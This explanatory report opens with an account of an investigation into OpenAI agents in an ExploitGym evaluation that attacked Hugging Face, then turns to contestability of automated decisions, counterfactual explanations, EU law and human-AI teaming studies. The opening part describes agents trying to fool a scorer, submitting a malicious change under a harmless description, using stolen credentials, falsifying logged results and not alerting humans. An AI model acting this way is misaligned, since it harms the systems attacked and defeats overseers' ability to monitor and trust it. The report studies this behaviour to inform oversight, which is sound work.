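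The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, the AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed the incident but had also taken part in it, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but doubt they would have noticed if it had.

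### Why the agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues' most surprising conclusion is that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored them. The obvious guess is that they were trying to steal the answers to their tasks.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not get them into the program. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible for this reason. Within hours, the agents found another way to produce the secret codes they had to submit as proof of success. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and came to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained improperly. So they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

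OpenAI had never set up this check. The agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks. An outsider who knew exactly how the test worked, and assumed that competent agents would know too, would have predicted that they would submit the codes and stop. In the terms of Bellot and colleagues, the agents were not grounded. Their messages and reasoning revealed the false belief.

To study motives more systematically, the investigators had AI readers classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The readers could assign several motives to each agent. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. When the readers had to choose one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

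These numbers don't distinguish well between the two explanations, because an agent might have wanted another agent's transcript to learn about the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Agents that joined in the busiest hour may also have differed from those that started the attack. A better argument for the investigators' conclusion is that many agents were already very confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so stolen solutions would have helped them little.

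The evidence that the agents knew they were doing something wrong is more direct. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, the AI readers found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to.

Wijk and colleagues say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They don't know why a large share of the agents stopped running at once early on 12 July. They also couldn't establish how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded these last three questions. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained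 to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests so readily, but the investigation didn't cover this either.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Almost everything the investigators said about motive came from chains of thought, and experiments with hints give some reason to doubt such evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Hase and Potts found a similarly low rate before they trained their model to mention hints.

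A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used hints that a model could exploit only by working through several steps, and the chain of thought then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. An agent that works for days is closer to this second case. It can't keep all its plans and intermediate results in its activations, so it has to write them down, which makes its text more likely to include what determined its actions.

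The agents in the Hugging Face incident also had little apparent reason to disguise their reasoning. They tried hard to hide improper actions from the scorer but seemed to assume that it wouldn't read their reasoning. A search for agents that manipulated their own chain of thought found none. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their reasoning, and the investigators suggest that this may be why the agents seemed unconcerned about it being read. If developers started to penalise reasoning about improper actions, agents might learn to leave it out of their chain of thought.

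Investigators can also check an agent's reasoning against what it did. In one case, the reasoning of two agents was consistent with the messages between them. The first agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for consent. The second agent reasoned that the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security) and posted a veto. The first agent then wrote that it would not send the email.

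In other cases, the agent's reasoning was a poor guide to what it did. An agent that had taken control of some of Hugging Face's computers decided not to restart or delete anything because of "huge ethical risks", but it kept using its stolen credentials. Someone who read only the ethical objection would have expected it to stop. Another agent wrote that it would keep a promise to run an experiment that was likely to make it fail its own task, but the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

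A confession in an agent's chain of thought is much better evidence than the absence of one. The AI readers found little reasoning about hiding from people, and what they found was weak. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same readers played down the malicious change that had a harmless description. And in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model's activations sometimes suggested that it suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down.

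Even a frank chain of thought can be hard to read. The agents wrote in clipped phrases full of private abbreviations. One considered keeping a method off the message board to avoid a "service patch", and the investigators couldn't tell whether that meant a software fix or any human response. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026.

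OpenAI nevertheless plans to rely more on this kind of evidence. Its report on the incident (OpenAI, 2026) lists chain-of-thought monitoring among the planned safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company now watches more closely which tools its agents use and what they do with them. The company needs both kinds of monitoring because tool records can show what an agent did even when the agent's reasoning leaves out its motive.

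### Logs that an agent cannot alter

A record of actions helps only if it is accurate. In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had replaced the recorded result of an action with a false one. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more ambitious falsification would have been harder to find. Developers should therefore keep logs where agents can't reach them, and record each action where it takes effect as well as where the agent requests it.

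Small gaps in a log can also make it hard to establish causes. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To work out whether one agent's message could have prompted another's decision, the investigators had to estimate these times from clues such as an agent checking the date. When they tested the method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error of that size could make an agent seem to have copied an idea it came up with first.

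Most outsiders never see records like these. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. It also notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for an analysis of root causes, but that the EU had not described how to do one or what information to use.

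### Running the episode again

Logs show what happened in one run. To find out why, investigators need to change something and see whether the outcome changes. For example, to test whether agents joined the attack because their tasks were impossible, they could restore 100 agents to the moment before each one joined, tell half of them that their task has no solution and will not count, and let all of them continue in a simulated copy of the network. If 45 of the 50 agents without this message joined but only 10 of the 50 with it did, that would be much stronger evidence than anything the agents wrote about their motives.

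The investigators couldn't do this with the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This precaution was reasonable, but it meant that nobody could test whether a different instruction, a solvable task or the absence of a message board would have prevented the attack. A developer could instead preserve such a model in a secure facility where outside investigators can run it without an internet connection.

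Reruns also have limits. The same agent may act differently each time, so investigators have to run many copies and compare how often each behaviour occurs. Restoring one agent for one decision is fairly easy, but the attack grew out of exchanges among hundreds of agents over several days. A second run of the whole episode might develop quite differently, and a simulated Hugging Face might lack the detail that mattered. An agent that realised it was in a simulation might also behave better than it had the first time.

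METR wants outside investigators to go further and trace bad behaviour to its source in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this would include checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from the company.

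### Who decides what investigators can see and say

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, supplied the records and could remove any non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they had to paraphrase others. They say that their report notes any other removals that were important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond the credits. But they admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

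The findings still have value. The investigators caught the gaps in OpenAI's first selection of transcripts, and OpenAI responded by giving them far more data. But that depended on the company's goodwill. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong argued that investigators should have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, and that the law should require this after sufficiently serious incidents if companies don't offer it. Investigators could then decide which dates to cover and go back for the missing transcripts without another invitation.

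## Giving people grounds to contest a decision

Outside investigators mainly want to know what happened, but when a program rejects someone's loan application, that person wants the bank to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call a decision contestable if the person has enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. They distinguish this from recourse, which means helping the person get a better decision next time, and from justification, which concerns whether anyone should be using the program at all.

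Suppose a bank approves a loan when

0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt ≥ 10,

with both amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 20 − 12 = 8, so the bank refuses her. If she accepts that the refusal was right, she can pay off some debt and apply again. If she thinks it was wrong, she needs four things to contest it.

| What she needs | What she could then argue | What a complete account of the program would supply |
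|---|---|---|
| The facts the bank used | "My debt is 12, not 15" | Which facts mattered, but not whether they are true |
| The rule it applied | "By your own rule, I should have got the loan" | The rule |
| The justification for the rule | "Debt shouldn't count this heavily" | Nothing |
| Someone with the power to change the outcome | Any of the above, with some chance of success | Nothing |

The bank's formula is as easy to understand as a program can be, but it doesn't include the reason for the number 0.8. Researchers who traced every step in a neural network that made the same decisions wouldn't find the reason either, just as they wouldn't find the reason for the tetracycline rule in MYCIN. Huang and Grote mention a case in which people predicted a student's grades from her school's past results. A perfect causal account could show that her school's record lowered her grade, but nothing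 inside the program can show whether it is fair to count a school's record against its students.

### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the facts that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations because they require no understanding of how the program works inside. To find one, a computer searches for the changed facts x′ that minimise

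λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x stands for the applicant's actual facts, f(x′) is the program's output for the changed facts, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures how far the changed facts are from the real ones. The computer increases λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ over all facts k,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely people differ on fact k. A change of £4,000 therefore counts for less if incomes vary a lot. This distance also tends to leave most facts unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

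The applicant needs two more points. An income of 44 would give her 22 − 12 = 10, and a debt of 12.5 would give her 20 − 10 = 10, so either change would reverse the refusal. If the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debt, the distances are 4/10 = 0.4 for the income change and 2.5/4 = 0.625 for the debt change, and the computer will report the income change. If the MAD is 10 for both, the debt change is closer, at 0.25 compared with 0.4.

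Both explanations are true and could help her plan, but neither shows that the rule is fair or that the bank applied it to the right facts. Suppose her real debt is 12, and the bank recorded 15 by mistake. With the correct figure, she would have scored 20 − 9.6 = 10.4 and got the loan. An explanation that mentions only her income gives her no reason to check the debt. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people find such mistakes, but Huang and Grote consider them an inefficient way to find errors in data.

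### What a feature attribution leaves open

Instead, many explanation tools use feature attribution, which gives each fact a number for its contribution to the result. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the case with a baseline, such as a typical applicant. Both are complete, meaning the contributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the baseline's.

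If the baseline is an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10, who scores 17, our applicant's income contributes 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5 and her debt contributes −0.8 × (15 − 10) = −4. Together they account for the nine-point difference between the baseline score of 17 and her score of 8.

An attribution of −5 for income doesn't always mean that a higher income would raise her score, though it would in this formula. Suppose a second bank's program treats debt in the same way and also gives 20 points for an income of 40 and 25 points for an income of 50, but between those incomes its points first fall, to 18 at an income of 44, and then rise. The attribution for income is again 20 − 25 = −5. Yet if the applicant's income rose from 40 to 44, she would gain two points at the first bank and lose two at the second.

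Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a program adds up separate contributions from each fact, the method treats each fact as if it were alone. If the program could be any of a sufficiently varied range of models, which ordinary neural networks easily provide, someone who sees only the attributions can't be sure of predicting the effect of a small change better than by random guessing. An attribution of zero also doesn't show that a fact made no difference, though Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred this about the criteria for admitting patients.

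The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may still work well for a particular program, and they usually do for simple formulas like the bank's. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, and a user can't tell from an attribution alone whether it has failed. The researchers recommend choosing a precise question and answering it by running the program many times with changed inputs.

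### Several explanations for one decision

The decision-maker usually chooses the distance or the baseline, and this choice can change the explanation. If the bank compares the applicant with someone who has an income of 30 and a debt of 5, her income contributes +5 and her debt −8. Her income now counts in her favour instead of against her, although the program and the decision are the same.

Wachter and colleagues found a similar effect in a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For one Black student with an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the network predicted a below-average result. The researchers looked for the smallest changes to the student's inputs that would have produced an average prediction, using three different measures of distance.

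| Distance | Grade average needed | Exam score needed | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, adjusted for how much each fact varies | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences divided by the MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first explanation would have the student aim for a grade average that is impossible on the usual four-point scale. The other two direct her to the exam. All three show that the network used her race, which is useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Wachter and colleagues note that this wouldn't by itself prove that the discrimination was illegal. The explanations for white students never mentioned race, so those students would not have learned that it mattered.

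This is only one small network, and two of the three explanations nearly agree, so it doesn't show how often explanations conflict in practice. But a company can clearly influence what people learn without saying anything false. Suppose our bank accepts a score of 8 from applicants in wealthier districts. A different address would then have got the applicant her loan, but the bank could tell her about the £4,000 of income instead. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help as long as the bank doesn't choose which ones to leave out.

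### Evidence that the decision was wrong

An explanation can reveal that a program behaves strangely without showing that a particular decision was wrong. For example, it might show a rejected loan applicant that requesting a larger loan would have improved her chances, which she could reasonably say makes no sense. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that such a conflict with common sense, even when common sense is right, shows only that the program makes an error somewhere among similar cases. Most programs make errors somewhere, and the decision to refuse her could still be correct.

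Common sense can also be wrong. Two nearly identical applicants should usually get the same answer, but not if one is 18 and the other is 17, too young to sign a contract.

Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should persuade the bank by its own standards. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Since it can't know who will, it accepts some risk and lends to anyone whose probability of repaying, given the facts it considers, is above a threshold. A refusal can therefore be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the bank misjudged her probability of repaying.

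The simplest evidence against a decision is an error in the data used to make it. If the applicant proves that her debt is 12, and the bank's own program approves her with that figure, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning its program. She needs to know what data the bank used and what the program decides with the corrected data, but not how the program works.

She might also have evidence that the program didn't use. For example, a student flagged for cheating by a program can produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A professor would take these into account, but a program with a fixed list of inputs can't. Even a perfect explanation of the program's reasoning might not expose a mistake, because its conclusion may be right given its inputs.

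The third kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good programs. Developers make many arbitrary choices during training, and different choices can produce programs that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such programs, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong, so Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the chance of an incorrect decision is at least 30%.

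That figure is the chance that a program picked at random from the 100 would judge her wrongly. It isn't the chance that her refusal was wrong, because if only 30 programs are wrong, they are the ones that approved her. The disagreement is still a good reason for a person to look at her file, since the bank would have no better grounds for relying on the program it happened to pick than on one that approved her.

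### Letting people put their own questions

An applicant who could run the program herself would not depend on the bank to choose the explanation. Huang and Grote propose giving people a limited number of queries, and Freiesleben and colleagues propose similar access. The applicant could enter her correct debt, or change only her address, and see whether the decision changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something close to this in place of attributions.

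Companies have some reason to resist, because people could use the answers to game the system or copy it. If the bank's program returned scores, an applicant who knew it used a formula of this type could work out both weights with two queries. Raising her income by 1 would add 0.5 points, and lowering her debt by 1 would add 0.8. If the program returned only "approve" or "refuse", it would reveal much less, but she could still check whether correcting a fact would change the decision.

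She also has to suspect something before she can test it with a query. That is easier with two facts than with two hundred, so she needs the list of facts first. However many queries she runs, she won't learn why the bank chose its rule.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has agreed. In those two cases, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to the data about them and to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

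In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that none of this amounted to a binding right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only once in the GDPR, in an introductory passage that isn't legally binding. The question remained open until the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, so its vague explanation apparently concerned a different result from the one behind the refusal. It claimed that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret.

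The Court held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand, so that she can contest the decision. A merely plausible explanation doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a complex formula or a description of every step, since most people couldn't use either. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

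Such an explanation could satisfy the Court and still leave CK with the same problems as the loan applicant, who learned that £4,000 more income would have helped but not that her recorded debt was wrong. CK's right to see her data partly makes up for this by letting her check the facts the company used, but the judgment gives her no right to test how the program would respond to corrected facts.

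Secrecy delayed CK's challenge but did not defeat it. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country can't exclude access in this way. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. This also helps with checking whether the company's account of its method is true. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had wanted CK to receive other people's scores so that she could check this herself, but a court can examine those scores without giving them to CK.

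But an Austrian court had already ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and its decision was final. The city authority responsible for enforcing it nevertheless accepted that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new. The Court of Justice returned the case to Vienna more than five years after the 2019 ruling. A right to an explanation is much less useful to a phone customer who has to fight this long to use it.

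According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*, the Court also decided in March 2026 that a company may refuse someone who asks for her data solely to claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR. Someone who wants to correct a credit decision has a different purpose, but she may now have to defend her motives.

### When a human takes part in the decision

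Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output, as *EU AI Act Article 86* on agentliability-eu.pages.dev explains. A person affected by the decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to the industry association Leaseurope.

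Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The new date for uses such as credit scoring is 2 December 2027. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none of which concerns Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates apply to requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

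So the right has probably applied since August 2026. A lender might dispute this, because the rules for classing a system as high-risk are themselves in Section 1 of Chapter III. It could argue that if those rules don't apply yet, no system counts as high-risk under Article 86.

The United States has a narrower but much older rule for loans. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons, either in the refusal notice (called an adverse-action notice) or on request. A typical reason, "excessive obligations in relation to income", would lead our applicant to check the debt figure, while being told that her income was £4,000 too low might not. But she still wouldn't know the formula or the threshold, so she couldn't work out whether a corrected figure would have been enough.

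### Explanation or review

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that researchers and regulators focus too much on why a program made a decision. It lists five ways a challenge can fail, and not knowing the reason is only one of them. People also need access to evidence, somewhere to bring the challenge, clear standards for judging it and a remedy if they win. For example, a website might tell a user exactly when it removed her post but give her no way to appeal.

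Some philosophers, whose arguments Huang and Grote summarise, add that a right to an explanation holds programs to a stricter standard than human officials, who often can't explain their decisions well either. But a person can at least give a human official new facts and ask her to reconsider. If a program has replaced the official, someone else must be able to consider those facts and revise the decision.

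Wachter and colleagues point out that if a person decides the case afresh and ignores the program, an explanation of the program's decision makes no practical difference. But by their analysis, the applicant can't use Article 22 to contest the new decision, because it no longer comes from a machine alone. If the program instead decides again after someone has corrected the data, she keeps the protection of Article 22.

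In most other cases, review works badly without evidence. A bank employee who sees only a score of 8 and a threshold of 10 has no reason to overrule the program. If the applicant can show that her debt is 12, the employee can correct the mistake without understanding how neural networks work. For errors of fact, giving people their data, a way to test corrections and a reviewer with authority therefore seems more useful than giving them a better explanation of the program. An explanation becomes more important when the program uses hundreds of facts and the applicant can't check them all.

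Contesting the rule itself is harder. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately judge decisions by the decider's own standards, so their evidence won't help an applicant who thinks the 0.8 is unfair. Huang and Grote say that developers and the institutions that use the system should justify it as a whole, with experts checking it on the public's behalf. That is reasonable, since one applicant can hardly test whether a formula treats thousands of people fairly, but she must then rely on a regulator or court to take up the question.

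These arguments rest on definitions, theorems and examples rather than the results of real appeals. A bank could test them by randomly assigning refused applicants to two groups. Both groups could request a human review, but only one would also get their data and a few queries. Independent experts would then recheck every refusal, including those nobody contested.

Counting successful appeals wouldn't show how many mistakes the bank corrects. Suppose each group contains 100 people whom the bank wrongly refused. With review alone, 60 people win their appeals, but only 30 of them were wrongly refused. With data and queries, 50 people win, and 45 of them were wrongly refused. The second group wins fewer appeals, but the bank corrects 50% more mistakes. Explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers much more confident but hardly more accurate. If data and queries affected applicants the same way,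 applicants would file more appeals without finding more errors.

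## Whether explanations help people work with an AI system

A bank employee who reviews a program's refusals has to decide when to overrule it, whether or not an applicant complains. Doctors who read scans with a program's help and programmers who hand work to a coding agent face the same choice. In each case, the aim is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone.

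Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases and a person in 80%. She uses her own judgement in 20% of cases, which she picks without regard to where the system errs. Together they are right in

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%

of cases, so the system would do better without her.

Now suppose she has learned to recognise a kind of case that the system often gets wrong, and the 20 cases in every 100 that she takes over include half of its errors. The system gets 75 of the other 80 right. If she still gets 80% of her cases right, she adds 16 correct answers, and the pair's accuracy is 91%. If her cases included all of the system's errors, the pair's accuracy would be 96%.

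A person working with an AI system helps only if she is right more often than the system in the cases she takes over. She can be less accurate than the system overall and still be useful, but she has to know something about where it goes wrong.

### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

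People with AI beat people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

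One of these experiments included two tasks on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They would have got the same 69% by using their own judgement in about 22% of cases, picked at random, and following the AI in the rest. When they had to identify birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Picking cases at random can't produce 90%, because the result would lie between 73% and 81%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

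Explanations made no significant difference in these experiments, and neither did showing how confident the AI was. The results varied so much between experiments that explanations may well have helped in some of them.

Most of those systems were not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, so the problem persists with newer systems. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have made mistakes.

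In the newer experiments, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation, but this compares experiments that also differed in other ways. The gain is relative to people working alone, and they can beat that score without learning anything about the system's errors, because anything that makes them follow a system that is better than they are more often will raise it. If the person in the example above overrode the system in 10% of cases instead of 20%, still at random, the pair's score would rise from 88% to 89%.

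### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. An explanation that reduces one can increase the other, so researchers need to report both.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports how explanations affected people's use of advice from a system that draws on several kinds of data. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, though that difference could be chance. If such a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, explanations would lead to almost four more correct decisions when the advice is right and at most about half of one fewer when it is wrong. That gain is worthwhile, but according to the paper, it should not be taken as evidence that people got better at telling good advice from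 bad.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants on decisions about tutoring. Both groups made more mistakes when they saw a wrong suggestion than when they had no AI. When the AI gave a wrong answer without reasoning, tutors made mistakes 66% of the time and online participants 76%. When it also gave written reasoning, tutors no longer did significantly better than online participants.

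One reason may be that people judge reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's chain of thought and found that users' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer. Users who missed an error trusted the model about as much as they did when its reasoning was sound. Readers who already agree with an answer have little reason to read the explanation closely enough to find a mistake.

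### Getting people to check

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. For example, if an AI says that a contract allows cancellation and points to the clause, a reader can check it in seconds. But if it lists the signs that led it to a diagnosis, a doctor may have to examine the patient again to confirm them.

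Cognitive forcing functions make it harder to accept advice without thinking. A program might withhold its recommendation until the user has committed to her own answer, or ask her why the recommendation could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which the second method reduced over-reliance significantly more than ordinary explanations did. But users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. The first method also saves a doctor no time on diagnosis, since she has to reach her own before she sees the program's.

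These methods don't always work either. *AI Watchdog* reports that three of them failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent can take dozens of steps before it delivers a result, so checking its work takes longer than checking a single answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. It normally shows a log of its actions with screenshots and summaries. In one early trial, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, according to the log. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

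The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the log. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The flowchart probably did badly because it drew attention to the overall plan, and an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a web page. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process was reasonable.

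For the final test, the researchers linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the log. Twelve people each judged four results with the new display and four with the old one.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

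Two extra correct verdicts are too few to show an improvement. The rise in confidence is more worrying, and the display's design may explain it. The display put a green tick next to every requirement the agent had logged as met, even when the agent was wrong, so people saw the agent's mistake again in a more convincing form.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

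They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so careful checking alone probably added less than five minutes per task. But a reviewer has to spend that extra time on correct code too, since she doesn't know in advance which code is defective.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people with more experience using agents did no better than those with less. This fits the suggestion that people who are good at a task know better when to distrust the AI. It gives little support to the hope that people will learn an agent's weaknesses just by using it.

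A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 cases. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Feedback about the hidden defects may work better. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions were correct. Participants then fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the next three tasks, up from 28%, though practice may account for some of the increase. Outside a laboratory, reviewers often never learn about the errors they missed.

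### When an update moves the errors

An update to an AI system can make what a person has learned about its failures wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them when she no longer should.

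To test this, the researchers paid people to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labels boxes as defective or not. The player earns 4 cents for accepting a correct label and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. She can also pay for a perfect answer and break even on that box. Marvin is right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earns 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents per 100 boxes. Players can make money only by learning which boxes Marvin gets wrong.

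Suppose Marvin fails on all blue squares, which make up 20 of every 100 boxes, and a player has learned to accept every label except those. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%, but she doesn't change her habits.

| Marvin's errors per 100 boxes | Correct labels she accepts | Wrong labels she accepts | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: 20 blue squares | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| After a compatible update: 15 small blue squares | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
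| After an incompatible update: 15 red circles | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |

In the experiment, the update came after 75 of 150 boxes. Players whose Marvin started making new kinds of error did worse than players who got no update, even though the update had made Marvin more accurate. Players did better when the update added no new errors. Players whose update added errors gradually learned the new pattern, but they found out after every box whether they had been right, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a patient came back.

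Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

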